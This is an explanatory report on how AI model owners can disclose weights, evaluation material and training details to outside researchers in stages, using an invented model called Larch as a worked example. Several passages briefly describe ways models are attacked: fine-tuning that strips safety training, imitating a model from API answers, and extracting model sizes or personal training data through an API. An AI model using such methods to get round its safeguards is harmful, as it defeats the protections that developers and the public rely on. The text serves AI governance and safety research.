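# Disclosing AI model information to outside researchers in stages, by category of access

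## What a model owner can disclose, and why in stages

In staged disclosure, the company or group that holds an artificial intelligence (AI) model, called the model owner, shares information about the model with chosen outside researchers one category at a time, and decides after each step whether to take the next. These researchers include academics, non-profit evaluators and hired auditors. The aim is to get their findings to the owner while it can still act on them, above all before it publishes the model for anyone to download, which it cannot undo. Most of the vocabulary comes from work done between 2020 and 2023 on how developers release models and how institutions share sensitive data without losing control of it.

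### Training, testing and using a model

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers begin by collecting and cleaning data. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. The finished weights are a computer file, and anyone with that file and powerful enough computers can run and alter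 the model without the owner.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from some point in its training. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Toby Shevlane proposed that owners offer outsiders several checkpoints as well as the finished model, so that outsiders can study how its abilities and behaviour developed. DeepMind had published this kind of analysis for its AlphaZero system.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including dangerous things such as helping to write malware. Performance in tests before launch often overstates how useful a system will be in practice, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evaluation gap. But tests can also understate dangerous abilities. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a test which only feeds in questions and reads the answers gives a lower bound on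 the worst behaviour, because someone who holds the weights can retrain the model to bring out more dangerous behaviour.

People use a finished model mainly in two ways. Through an application programming interface (API), a user's program sends requests to a model on the owner's servers, and the owner can record the requests, limit them or cut the user off. A user who downloads the weights runs the model on their own machine, where the owner can't see how it is used. The user may also be able to remove the model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful training examples undid a model's safety training. In an open-weight release, the owner publishes the weights for anyone to download. A hosting site can later take the file down, but that doesn't remove copies people have already made.

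### Why owners need outsiders, and what they risk

Irene Solaiman (2023) grants in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that developers probably understand their own systems best, but argues that judging a system's effects on the world takes a range of expertise that one organisation rarely has. Her example is Galactica, a language model that Meta released with a public demonstration. Members of the public pointed out risks such as the generation of disinformation, and Meta withdrew the demonstration within three days. Meta's staff may already have known about those risks, but the episode shows that outside scrutiny can change an owner's decision.

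A test also finds only the kinds of flaws its designers thought to look for. In one study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. An owner who tested only on American questions would have missed this gap. Having more people look for flaws makes it more likely that someone will find one, though the same report adds that this is not guaranteed.

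Some disclosures, however, cannot be reversed. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, planned to release its model in stages in 2022, first as a version hosted on its own servers and later by releasing the weights. Solaiman reports that the weights leaked twelve days after the hosted version appeared. Stability AI could not recall the leaked copies the way Meta could switch off a demonstration.

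### The copy problem and the bundling problem

Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, describe the difficulty in terms that they and others first developed for personal data. They start by asking who should be able to know what, when, and what they should be able to do with the knowledge. Several obstacles make this question hard to answer well, and two of them matter most for disclosure.

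The copy problem is that whoever receives information gains control over its use, and usually no technical barrier stops them from passing it on. For example, the buyer of a set of personal records can copy it and resell it without telling the original owner. *Revealing the Landscape of Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in the Context of Data Markets* (2021) treats this as a major reason why organisations stay out of data markets. Contracts and lawsuits can punish the resale but do not retrieve the records.

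The bundling problem is that the information somebody needs often comes attached to information they do not need. A customer who shows a driver's licence at a bar to prove they are old enough also reveals their height and eye colour. Showing only the date of birth would not work, because the doorman relies on the rest of the card, especially the photograph, to know that the date belongs to this customer.

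A researcher who wants to know whether a model treats two groups of job applicants differently needs only its answers to thousands of questions. If the owner sends the model's weights instead, the researcher can also retrain the model for any purpose, and so can anyone who later gets the file from the researcher or a thief.

An API protects a model's weights well but its abilities less well, because a user can copy the API's answers and, with enough of them, train a second model to imitate the first. Bluemke and colleagues' conclusion that API access solves both problems, by giving the researcher what the evaluation requires without releasing the weights, is therefore too strong. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020), the earlier paper that set out the framework, held that nobody can ever truly solve the copy problem, only reduce the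 harm.

Outsiders also worry about what Bluemke and colleagues call the edit problem, in which an owner can change information before sharing it and the recipient cannot tell. For example, an auditor who tested a model in March cannot easily confirm that customers are using the same model in April. Relying on a trusted third party does not solve the problem, because that party would then know more than anyone else and would itself need oversight.

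### Solaiman's three categories

If the trouble lies in handing over too much at once, it helps to know what the parts are. Solaiman, who wrote her paper at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for others to use and download, sorts the parts of an AI system into three categories, which overlap somewhat:

- Access to the model itself: the weights, and the ability to query the model, adapt it or otherwise examine it and do research on it.
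- Components that enable risk analysis: the parts of the development process that give further insight into the model. She includes its capabilities, its known risks, the training data and how the developer chose them, information on the people who helped to adapt the model, and the results of evaluations. Owners may hold these back because of intellectual property, consent or privacy.
- Components that enable replication: a technical paper on the training process, the training code, settings such as the batch size (how many examples the network processes between adjustments), and records from the training run such as the training loss (how wrong the model's predictions were as training went on). Owners may withhold these for fear of competitors and of misuse, and Solaiman rates the danger of misuse here as high.

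The second and third categories appear below as risk-analysis material and replication material.

Solaiman used the categories to describe what developers release. Bluemke and colleagues suggest that researchers use them to state exactly which information a project needs, whether it concerns bias, safety, performance or the model's inner workings. The owner can then separate that information from the rest, which helps address the bundling problem. Someone checking an owner's claim to have tested for bioweapons knowledge would ask for the evaluation results and the method behind them, but would not need the training code. Someone studying how a model represents a concept internally needs the model's computations and may have little use for the company's risk documents. However, the paper makes this suggestion in only a few sentences and gives no procedure for turning a research question into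 a list of materials.

Later proposals combine access to the model with documents about it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out three levels. The lowest pairs black-box access, in which the researcher sees only inputs and outputs, with minimal information. The middle level pairs grey-box access, which adds some internal signals, with substantial information. The highest pairs white-box access, in which the researcher can see the weights and internal computations, with comprehensive information.

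Solaiman's paper is better known for its gradient of release, a scale of six positions from fully closed to fully open. Only the developer can study a fully closed system, as was the case with DeepMind's Gopher. The next four positions are gradual or staged release; hosted access through a website or app, as with the image generator Midjourney; API access, as with OpenAI's GPT-3; and downloadable weights. The developer of a fully open system publishes every component, as the volunteer collective EleutherAI did with GPT-J. Greater openness makes audits and community research easier but makes misuse harder to control.

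The categories are still needed alongside the gradient because hosted and API access concern only the model, as Solaiman notes. An owner can therefore keep the weights private and still publish full evaluation results, or publish the weights and disclose nothing about the data. Staged release also fits poorly on the gradient, since it describes a timetable, while the neighbouring levels describe the access available at a given time.

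Opening a component does not make it usable either. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) compares what people need to work with different models. Anyone could download Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, but running even a reduced-precision version on one's own machines took at least eight high-end graphics processors. The paper estimates that the processors alone cost $200,000 or more at early 2025 prices. A university group without that budget may learn more by using a good API than by downloading the model.

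### Structured access

Structured access means letting people use a model without giving them a copy of it. Shevlane (2022) proposed it in *Structured Access* as a general approach to deploying AI, observing that a model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use. The owner needs controls on who may use the model and for what. The owner also needs controls on modification and reproduction, so that users can't get around the first set by altering the model or building another like it. Shevlane's main early case was OpenAI's handling of GPT-3. Approved users reached the model through an API, and OpenAI banned some uses, such as spam, and could cut off anyone who broke the rules. Outsiders were still able to study the model's truthfulness and biases.

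Shevlane argues that publishing the harmless information and withholding the rest works for facts but not for know-how. A state can, for example, reveal how many warheads it has and keep their locations secret. But a blueprint or a piece of code can serve both good and bad ends, so the recipient knows either too little to use it at all or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot they feared would give offensive replies. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. People who found a substitute for that code online had the complete chatbot, while everyone else had a model they couldn't use.

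The argument applies differently to each of Solaiman's categories. The model is a tool, which an owner can lend. Evaluation results are mostly facts, so an owner can share some and hold back others, or redact passages that would show readers how to carry out an attack. Training code is know-how. Shevlane thinks structured access could extend to training software, but he does not work out how. For now, an owner who shares training code relies mainly on having chosen a trustworthy recipient.

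Critics can object that structured access leaves too much power with AI companies, which may judge badly or in their own commercial interest. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and that free distribution does not spread power evenly anyway. For example, handcuffs are on general sale, but the police still make the arrests. In the first reply, Shevlane more or less concedes the point, since the company decides until an outside body sets the rules. The objection is stronger for research access than for ordinary use, because the company granting permission is also the one being studied.

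### Staged disclosure and staged release

Staged disclosure, which gives researchers information about a model in steps, is easy to confuse with staged release, which makes the model itself available to users or the public in steps. An owner can do either without the other. For example, it could let a few auditors read its evaluation files for two months and then launch to everyone on one day, or it could launch to progressively larger groups of customers and tell researchers nothing.

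In 2019 OpenAI used "staged release" to describe publishing its language model GPT-2 in four sizes, smallest first, over nine months. According to the post *Staged release*, people now apply the phrase mostly to models that never leave the owner's servers, where it has no precise definition. It can mean offering a weaker version first, admitting a few users first, or switching off certain functions at the start. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for release to progressively larger groups. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) had in mind a sequence from research papers to an API and finally to the weights. Readers therefore learn little from a promise of "staged release" unless the owner names the stages.

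The post's author doubts that staged release adds much when an owner already does a good job of assessing risks before launch and guarding against misuse afterwards, and thinks it matters more when the owner does these things badly. The same reasoning supports asking outsiders early, since an owner is poorly placed to judge how good a job it is doing.

In practice the two processes can run together. Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners first evaluated the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, that wider access and an API followed, and that Z.AI, the model's developer, released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. The first step gave outsiders a chance to report before anything irreversible happened. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so the account comes from an interested party, and it omits what the partners found and whether the findings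 changed anything.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) sets out four levels of disclosure for the materials behind a safety study, none of which depends on whether customers can use the model. The levels are: public; public with redactions; shared with vetted third parties under agreed terms; and deferred. When disclosure is deferred, the researchers register now that they are withholding something and why, then release it once the risk has fallen. This is useful to outsiders even before they have access, because they at least learn that the material exists.

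To disclose in stages, an owner first sorts its information into three categories: the model, risk-analysis material and replication material. It then works out how much access each research question needs, chooses the researchers and agrees on terms with them. It opens each category under separate conditions, in an order that leaves time to act on the findings, and considers those findings when it decides on release.

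## Sorting a model's information into three categories

A model's owner that wants to disclose its information one category at a time first needs an inventory of the files, records and kinds of access that an outsider could ask for. For each item, the owner notes its category, what a researcher could learn from it, and what a competitor or attacker would gain.

### Making the inventory

Owners can start from the 100 yes-or-no questions, or indicators, that *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses to score AI companies on what they make public. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and code, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards. An owner can skip the questions that concern only the company, such as whether it publishes an organisation chart. It has to rephrase the rest, because the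 index measures whether information is public, while the owner needs to know whether the information exists and who has it.

For each item, the owner should record:

- the exact version of the model it belongs to;
- who holds it, since a cloud provider may have the only figures on how much energy the training used;
- whether anyone outside the company has rights over it, such as a publisher that licensed its articles for training;
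- whether it is already public;
- the reason for withholding it, if there is one.

The last entry discourages the owner from changing its reasons later. An owner that has written "competition" next to its training settings will find it harder to tell researchers that it is protecting the public.

The work takes weeks. Wan and colleagues gave companies four weeks to answer all 100 questions, and up to two more weeks on request, so that the companies could collect information from different teams and clear it for publication. Seven of the 23 companies they contacted agreed to take part, and one that declined said its team was too busy.

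Outsiders can start checking an owner's inventory against public information, and an AI agent can do some of the searching. Wan and colleagues tried this on six companies that had not sent in answers. For an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information that the human team had missed, while for eight it missed information that the team had found. It did worse on data, computing power and code, where it found something extra on at most one indicator per company and missed as many as eight. They think this is because the answers are buried in a few technical documents. Experts also had to remove results that only looked relevant.

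### A worked example

Larch is an invented language model with 70 billion weights. Each weight takes up 16 bits (two bytes), so the file is about 140 gigabytes (GB) and fits on an ordinary external drive. Customers use Larch through an API, and its owner is considering an open-weight release.

| Item | Category | What a researcher learns | What a competitor or attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model | How the model computes its answers, and what it can do after retraining | A working model to run, alter or sell without the owner's controls |
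| API | Model | How the model answers questions of the researcher's choice | Answers for training an imitation; chances to look for ways past the safeguards |
| Fine-tuning (further training) through the API | Model | How easily more training brings out dangerous behaviour | A customised model, for as long as the owner allows it |
| Checkpoints | Model, also replication | When an ability or bias appeared | Versions from before safety training; clues to the training method |
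| Training data | Risk analysis, also replication | Whether the data contain private, biased or dangerous text, or answers to tests | A main ingredient of a rival model; personal and copyrighted text |
| Data documentation | Risk analysis | Where the data came from and how the owner filtered them | Which mixture of sources worked; grounds for a copyright claim |
| Evaluation results | Risk analysis | What the owner tested and how the model did | Which harmful tasks the model does well |
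| Evaluation code and prompts | Risk analysis | Whether the results hold up when someone else runs the tests | Dangerous questions, perhaps with answers; a way to train for the test |
| Descriptions of safeguards | Risk analysis | Which risks the owner addressed, and how | Hints for getting round the safeguards |
| Training code | Replication | Whether the owner trained the model as it claims | A large saving in engineering work |
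| Settings | Replication | Which choices might explain a behaviour | Fewer failed experiments |
| Training logs | Replication | Where training went wrong and what the owner changed | A record to compare with their own attempt |

The entries in the last column depend on what the recipient already has. Once Larch's weights are public, access to the owner's fine-tuning service adds little beyond convenience. A description of the API's filters also becomes less sensitive, because those filters run on the owner's servers and don't apply to downloaded copies. The owner should therefore fill in the column twice, once for the present and once for after an open-weight release.

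It also depends on the recipient. Brammer (2023), in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, applies a test from earlier research to technical papers, asking whether the reader could have got the same knowledge in some other legitimate way. The people who gain most are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. A leading AI company would learn little from Larch's settings, and a hobbyist could not afford to use them. The most likely beneficiary is a firm with plenty of chips but no experience of training a model this size.

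### Items that fit two categories

Some items don't fit neatly into one of Solaiman's categories. Training data count as risk-analysis material, but nobody can rebuild the same model without all of the original data, even with every replication component. Conversely, researchers can study replication material for social effects such as bias.

Solaiman sorts each component by its most straightforward use. That works for describing a release, but a recipient may use the component for something else. For staged disclosure, a better rule is to split each component into parts that each serve one purpose, and to handle anything that can't be split this way under the conditions for its more harmful use.

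Larch's training data split fairly well between risk-analysis and replication material. The owner can describe the data's sources, languages and subjects in a document, count how many test questions also appear in the data, and offer a search tool that reports whether a given text is in the collection. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), a study of what developers publish about pre-training, mentions an existing method for such searches called Data Portraits. The document, the overlap count and the search tool are risk-analysis material, and the full text falls under the stricter conditions for replication material.

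A drawback of the split is that a search tool finds only what the researcher thinks to look for. Islam and Zaman cite an examination of C4, a large collection of web text, which found unexpected sources and test questions. It also found that the filters had removed a disproportionate amount of text associated with minorities. A search of the finished collection could show only that such text was scarce. To find out why, the researcher needs the filtering code or the unfiltered data.

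That makes the filtering code a borderline item as well. Brammer warns that publishing the code a developer used to clean, label and load its data makes the model easier to reproduce. The owner of Larch could separate the filtering rules from the rest of the training code and let a researcher run them on sample texts to see which texts they reject.

Checkpoints are easier to sort. A researcher who wants to know when Larch learned to write malware needs the weights from several points in training, and 20 sets of them take up 2.8 terabytes. Continuing training from a checkpoint exactly as the owner did also requires the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. In a common set-up of Adam, a widely used algorithm, these averages and a more precise copy of the weights add 12 bytes per weight, or 840 GB per checkpoint. The owner can leave out this extra data and treat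 the rest of the checkpoint as it treats the model. It should be at least as careful with checkpoints from before safety training as with the finished weights, because those versions have not yet been trained to refuse anything.

Reward design, meaning how the developer scored the model's answers during post-training, is a similar case. If Larch flatters its users, a researcher will want to know whether training rewarded flattery. The written criteria are risk-analysis material, while the scoring software would help a competitor train a model in the same way. But the software may reward things that aren't in the criteria, so the owner can let the researcher submit pairs of answers and see their scores without receiving the software.

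Almost everything in the inventory has a harmful use, so an owner could abuse the rule about harmful uses. To help prevent this, the rule should count only harm to people outside the company, because a contract can deal with most commercial losses. The rule also determines only the conditions of access, not whether to grant it. Even when a subject is sensitive, some information about it can be published, as security measures show. Wan and colleagues found that eight of 13 companies describe how they prevent theft of their weights, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security when they withhold other information. Wan and colleagues believe that a description at this level weakens security little or not at all, though they did not test this.

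Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, note that users may be able to extract information about one part of a model through access to another. For example, Solaiman reports that outsiders used EleutherAI's testing software to work out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the API. Islam and Zaman cite researchers who recovered training examples, some with personal information, from a model's answers. Larch's owner therefore can't promise the people in its training data that an open-weight release will keep their data private. The owner should record such links in the inventory so that releasing an unrestricted item doesn't also reveal a restricted one.

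### Finer schemes

The three categories show an owner roughly how sensitive an item is, but not who would receive it or what they could do with it. Kembery and colleagues cover both. In their terms, a model aspect is anything a developer could share. An access style is what the recipient may do with it, such as sampling outputs, inspecting, fine-tuning or modifying. An access group is a set of recipients with similar needs and permissions, such as government bodies, auditors or the general public.

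This helps with items for which "yes" and "no" are both poor answers. Larch's owner might let auditors inspect the weights on its own machines while the public samples outputs through the API. But the twelve items in the table, with four styles and five groups, produce 12 × 4 × 5 = 240 combinations. Many make no sense, such as fine-tuning an evaluation report, and the owner can avoid most of the work by considering only the combinations that someone requests. The owner still has to decide what to put in each box of the bigger grid. Kembery and colleagues say evidence on the risks and benefits of different access styles is generally lacking, and they regard the existing lists of styles as provisional.

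Brammer, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, concentrates on risk. Her matrix has seven levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and six kinds of risk:

- malicious use;
- a race to the bottom, in which developers cut corners to keep up with each other;
- abilities the developer did not foresee;
- failure to follow rules and safeguards;
- loss of human control;
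- reinforcement of bias.

The colour of each of the 42 cells shows one of five risk levels. Most risks rise with access, but not steadily. For the race to the bottom, Brammer rates ordinary API access as low risk and a published technical paper as medium, because rivals who read the paper may learn a good deal about how to build a competing model. This supports giving replication material its own category, since a paper looks safer than an API on a single scale from closed to open.

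The matrix also separates risks that come from the developer's own choices, such as biased training data, from those that come from users, such as criminals who retrain the model. Larch's owner can fix a problem with its data before release, but it can do little to stop criminals from retraining the model after an open-weight release.

However, the matrix is too coarse to guide particular disclosures. It rates access to a whole system, so an owner can't look up a rating for training logs or evaluation results. Brammer leaves out the benefits of access and the timing of release. The ratings also rest partly on the judgement of a working group that met in 2023, before today's models existed. An owner can still read the matrix in an afternoon and use it to spot overlooked risks. Making a new one would be much more work, since the original took about six months of surveys, interviews and meetings.

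Component lists give more detail about the items themselves. Brammer's list of the most commonly released components has only four entries: the model's architecture (its structure), its weights, the code to run and train it, and the algorithms that adjust the weights. An owner who worked from this list would miss the data and the evaluations, and so most of the risk-analysis material. Wan and colleagues' indicators are far more detailed, with separate entries for an evaluation's results, the code and prompts needed to repeat it, and the overlap between the test and the training data. Under three broad categories, an owner could publish a bar chart of test scores and claim to have shared its evaluations. The finer list makes such a claim easy to check but takes several weeks of work.

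For a single model like Larch, the three categories are enough to set the basic conditions. The indicators are a good check for omissions, and the owner can add styles and groups when it receives a request.

### What owners make public

The index also shows how much companies already publish. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on what were their flagship models as of May 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. The counts below are for items similar to those in Larch's inventory.

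| Public information | Category | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model | 5 |
| Provision of API credits to outside researchers | Model | 5 |
| Results of capability evaluations | Risk analysis | 12 |
| Code and prompts to repeat them | Risk analysis | 2 |
| Results of risk evaluations, at release | Risk analysis | 4 |
| Code and prompts to repeat them | Risk analysis | 1 |
| Tests of how well safeguards work | Risk analysis | 3 |
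| Size of the training data | Risk analysis | 5 |
| Overlap between training data and tests | Risk analysis | 0 |
| Code to train and run the model | Replication | 1 |
| Computing power for the final training run | Replication | 2 |

Within risk analysis, companies publish the most about their models' capabilities, which helps them sell. Twelve companies report capabilities, but only four report risk evaluations at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risk evaluations could expose a company to lawsuits. Hardly any companies provide the means to check the results. The capability scores are also hard to interpret, because a model that saw the test questions in training may score well without having the ability being tested.

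Replication material is the least public. Of these 13 companies, only IBM released the code to train and run its model. Several that publish their models' weights, including Meta and DeepSeek, withheld it. More broadly, developers released most of the models that Stanford University's annual AI Index tracks without training code, and an API was the most common form of release in 2025, according to Help Net Security's article *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026).

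These figures cover only what companies publish, so they may understate what companies share privately with chosen researchers. Outsiders have little way to check. In the index, only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they give anyone special access and roughly how many users have it.

The index's average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. The 2025 edition was the first to change the criteria, according to Stanford HAI's summary of the index, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. In Wan and colleagues' revision, 55 of the 100 indicators are new, only nine are unchanged, and several of the old ones are stricter. Some of the decline does reflect reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

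Islam and Zaman avoid the problem of changing criteria by applying the same 24 indicators to every model. They looked only at pre-training, in 41 releases or groups of releases whose weights anyone can download. For 27 of these, the developer published the weights but little of what went into them. For the other 14, the developer published much more, such as training code and either the data or enough information to reproduce it. The first group met 5.2 of the 24 indicators on average, and the second met 16.1. Islam and Zaman acknowledge that some of this gap follows from their definitions, since they used the publication of code and data both to group the models and to score them.

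The details are more useful to Larch's owner. Of the 27 open-weight models, developers disclosed the size of the training data for 23, but they adequately explained how they acquired the data for only five and gave the mix of languages for only two. None of the models came with training code or enough detail to reproduce the data. If Larch's owner released the weights and a few pages about the size of its data, it would be doing about as much as its peers, but researchers would still not know where the data came from.

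Publishing more files doesn't answer every question either. All 14 of the more open models met the indicators for training code and for reproducible data, yet none had an adequate statement of the language mix. A researcher could perhaps work it out from the files, but would have to process a huge amount of text to learn something the developer could have written in a short table. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a worse result for data. None of the 16 notable open releases it examined included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, a body that defines open-source licensing. The two studies covered different models and applied different standards, and Islam and Zaman's sample includes research projects such as Pythia and OLMo.

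Developers also don't reliably disclose as much as they did for earlier releases. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of consecutive releases from the same model families. The score fell in 11 pairs, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Some changes didn't show in the totals. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but the newer model gained credit on three indicators, including the type of hardware, and lost it on three others, including the computing power for the final run. Meta's first Llama report named the data sources and gave the share of each. The Llama 3.1 report explained how the data was processed better than its predecessor did, but did not go back to naming the sources.

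Some of these losses may be less serious than they look. Islam and Zaman judged all documents as they stood in August 2026, so developers had had more time to add to the older ones. ChatGPT did the first round of scoring. Both researchers checked every score, but the second researcher worked from existing records and could have repeated earlier mistakes. An indicator also counts as lost when the developer kept the same procedure but did not say so. To prevent this, Islam and Zaman recommend that every release state which earlier descriptions still apply, which have changed, and where to find the evidence. An owner that records a version for each item in its inventory can write this statement with little extra work.

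## Working out how much access a research question needs

An owner with an inventory knows what it could disclose, but not how much a particular study needs. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, call the target "minimally sufficient access", the least access that lets a researcher do the proposed work. The researcher and the owner need to work out that minimum together, because the researcher knows the methods and the owner knows the model.

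### From a question to a request

"Is Larch safe?" is too broad a question to show what access it needs. A researcher can turn it into a request in four steps:

1. Write down a finding that the study might report, such as "Larch recommends women for interview less often than men with the same CV", and the result that would prove it wrong.
2. List what somebody has to do to the model to get that result, such as asking it questions, training it further or reading its internal computations.
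3. List the facts needed to interpret the result, such as which version of the model answered and what standing instructions it had.
4. Estimate the number of answers, the computing power and the working days.

The third step is easy to forget. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who tried to explain a model's odd behaviour by assuming that its developer had rewarded it for answers people prefer. After publication, several credible sources told the author that the developer hadn't done so, which meant the explanation no longer applied. Another group dropped a comparison between two families of OpenAI models because it couldn't tell whether they differed in only one training step. The companies could have solved both problems with a few sentences about how they trained the models.

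For each requested item, the owner then asks which finding the researcher would lose without it. If neither side can name a finding, the item comes off the list. Otherwise, the owner asks whether a weaker form of the item, such as a search tool instead of the full training data, would support the same finding. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) mentions another option, in which auditors develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, and the owner runs the finished tests on the real ones. An owner that still refuses an item should name the lost finding in its reply so the researcher can report the limitation.

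This test has the same weakness as structured access in general, which is that the company under study carries it out. Bucknall and Trager suggest that a board independent of the company's own research could weigh each project's benefits and drawbacks. Casper and colleagues would instead have the owner object to specific requests and someone else rule on the objections, which puts more of the burden on the owner to justify refusing an item.

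The test also suits people who know what they are looking for. A researcher who wants to explore Larch for unexpected behaviour can't name the finding in advance and would fail at the first step. The owner could give such a researcher broad access on its own machines for a short period, and extend the access if the researcher finds something.

### Five kinds of access

Both sides need the same words for what the researcher will do. Bucknall and Trager sort access into five categories:

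| Category | What it allows | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Sending prompts automatically and reading the answers; seeing how likely the model was to choose other words; changing how it chooses | Measuring how often the model refuses |
| Fine-tuning | Training the model further on examples, with a custom measure of error, or by rewarding good answers | Testing whether safety training survives retraining |
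| Inspecting internals | Reading the weights, and the numbers the model computes from them for a given input | Looking for signs that the model registers an applicant's sex |
| Modifying internals | Changing those numbers while the model runs | Switching off part of the model to see whether a behaviour stops |
| Additional information | Learning about the training data, training process and structure; using checkpoints and related models of different sizes | Finding the size at which an ability appears |

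Each category contains smaller permissions. Within sampling, for example, the most basic permission is to read the model's answers. A model builds an answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. A researcher who can see these probabilities learns which other tokens the model might have picked and how likely each was. Another permission lets a researcher change the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so a rare but dangerous answer might never appear.

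Some experiments work without full access to the model. Inspecting and modifying are separate permissions, so an owner can let a researcher switch off part of a model without seeing the numbers it contains. Researchers can also train a probe, a small program that looks for a particular concept in the model's activations (the numbers its units compute for a given input). They don't need to see the activations to do this.

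The first four categories subdivide what Solaiman calls access to the model. The fifth, additional information, spans more than one of her categories because it includes checkpoints, which are versions of the model, as well as data documentation and details of the training process. An owner therefore has to look up each item in its inventory before deciding on conditions. Bucknall and Trager designed the taxonomy for language models built on the transformer, the usual design today, and it fits other systems only partly.

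### What researchers used, and what they went without

Bucknall and Trager examined 66 AI safety papers published since 2020 to find out which kinds of access matter in practice. They took 30 from the publications of five organisations (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture) and 36 from papers that cited those. In the table, "own model" means the researchers or their organisation had built the model they studied.

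| Field | Papers | Own model | API | Open-source model | Mixed | Most important access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment: making models behave as users want | 19 | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 | Fine-tuning, related models, training information |
| Evaluation: measuring abilities and safety | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Sampling, related models, sometimes fine-tuning |
| Interpretability: explaining how models work inside | 25 | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 | Inspecting and modifying weights and activations |
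| Robustness: coping with attacks and unfamiliar inputs | 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, gradients |

Gradients show how a small change in each weight would alter the model's error.

Almost every paper sampled from a model, and nearly three-quarters of the alignment papers fine-tuned one. No alignment or interpretability paper relied on an API alone. Of the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 used only their own organisation's models, compared with one of the 18 papers by academics.

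The count covers only published papers, so it misses projects that researchers gave up. Bucknall and Trager therefore also interviewed 12 AI researchers. Seven, all based mainly in universities, said that a lack of suitable models often determined which projects they pursued. One said their lab had settled on other projects to avoid the limitations. Eight interviewees complained about missing information on models. Seven said they couldn't properly study abilities that appear only in larger models using the models they could download.

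Interviewees working on evaluation were more content with their access, since they could still learn a lot by asking a model questions. Getting enough answers for reliable statistics could be expensive, though, and they expected to need deeper access as models became more capable. Those who discussed interpretability agreed that its methods were at an early stage but disagreed about whether these methods could ever establish that a model is safe.

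On this basis, Bucknall and Trager recommend a special API for researchers with:

- better information about the models;
- token probabilities and a choice of sampling methods;
- versions that stay available after newer ones come out;
- fine-tuning;
- families of related models.

They leave out reading and changing the model's internals, because these are sensitive and few methods were ready to use them.

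The paper dates from 2023, and companies have since released much larger models for download. These models help someone studying language models in general, but not someone who needs to know about Larch.

### Access levels for dangerous-capability evaluations

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Jacob Charnock and four co-authors, gives a more detailed scheme for pre-release tests of dangerous abilities. It describes what an evaluator receives along three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and time.

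Access to the model ranges from black-box to white-box, but people draw the boundaries differently. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning under white-box access. A contract that specifies "grey-box access" could therefore exclude fine-tuning even if that was the main thing the evaluator wanted, so listing the permitted operations is safer.

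Charnock and colleagues divide information into four kinds, each with three levels of disclosure. "Dual-use" describes knowledge that serves both legitimate and harmful purposes.

| Information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Topics and sources the owner excluded; dual-use topics it included | Share of dual-use material; estimate of how much got past the filters | Detailed composition; filtering methods; controlled searches of the data |
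| Deployment set-up | The model's standing instructions; the tools it can use | Non-public settings for tools, data access and sampling | Design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
| Internal evaluations | Statements about the tests, including conflicting results | Methods, sample sizes and margins of error | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | List of safeguards and known weaknesses | Design, thresholds and error rates of filters | Direct access to filters; safety training data; rules on staff access |

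A minimal disclosure can be a single statement. OpenAI told METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR could infer that it probably hadn't missed anything OpenAI knew about, but it had no way to check.

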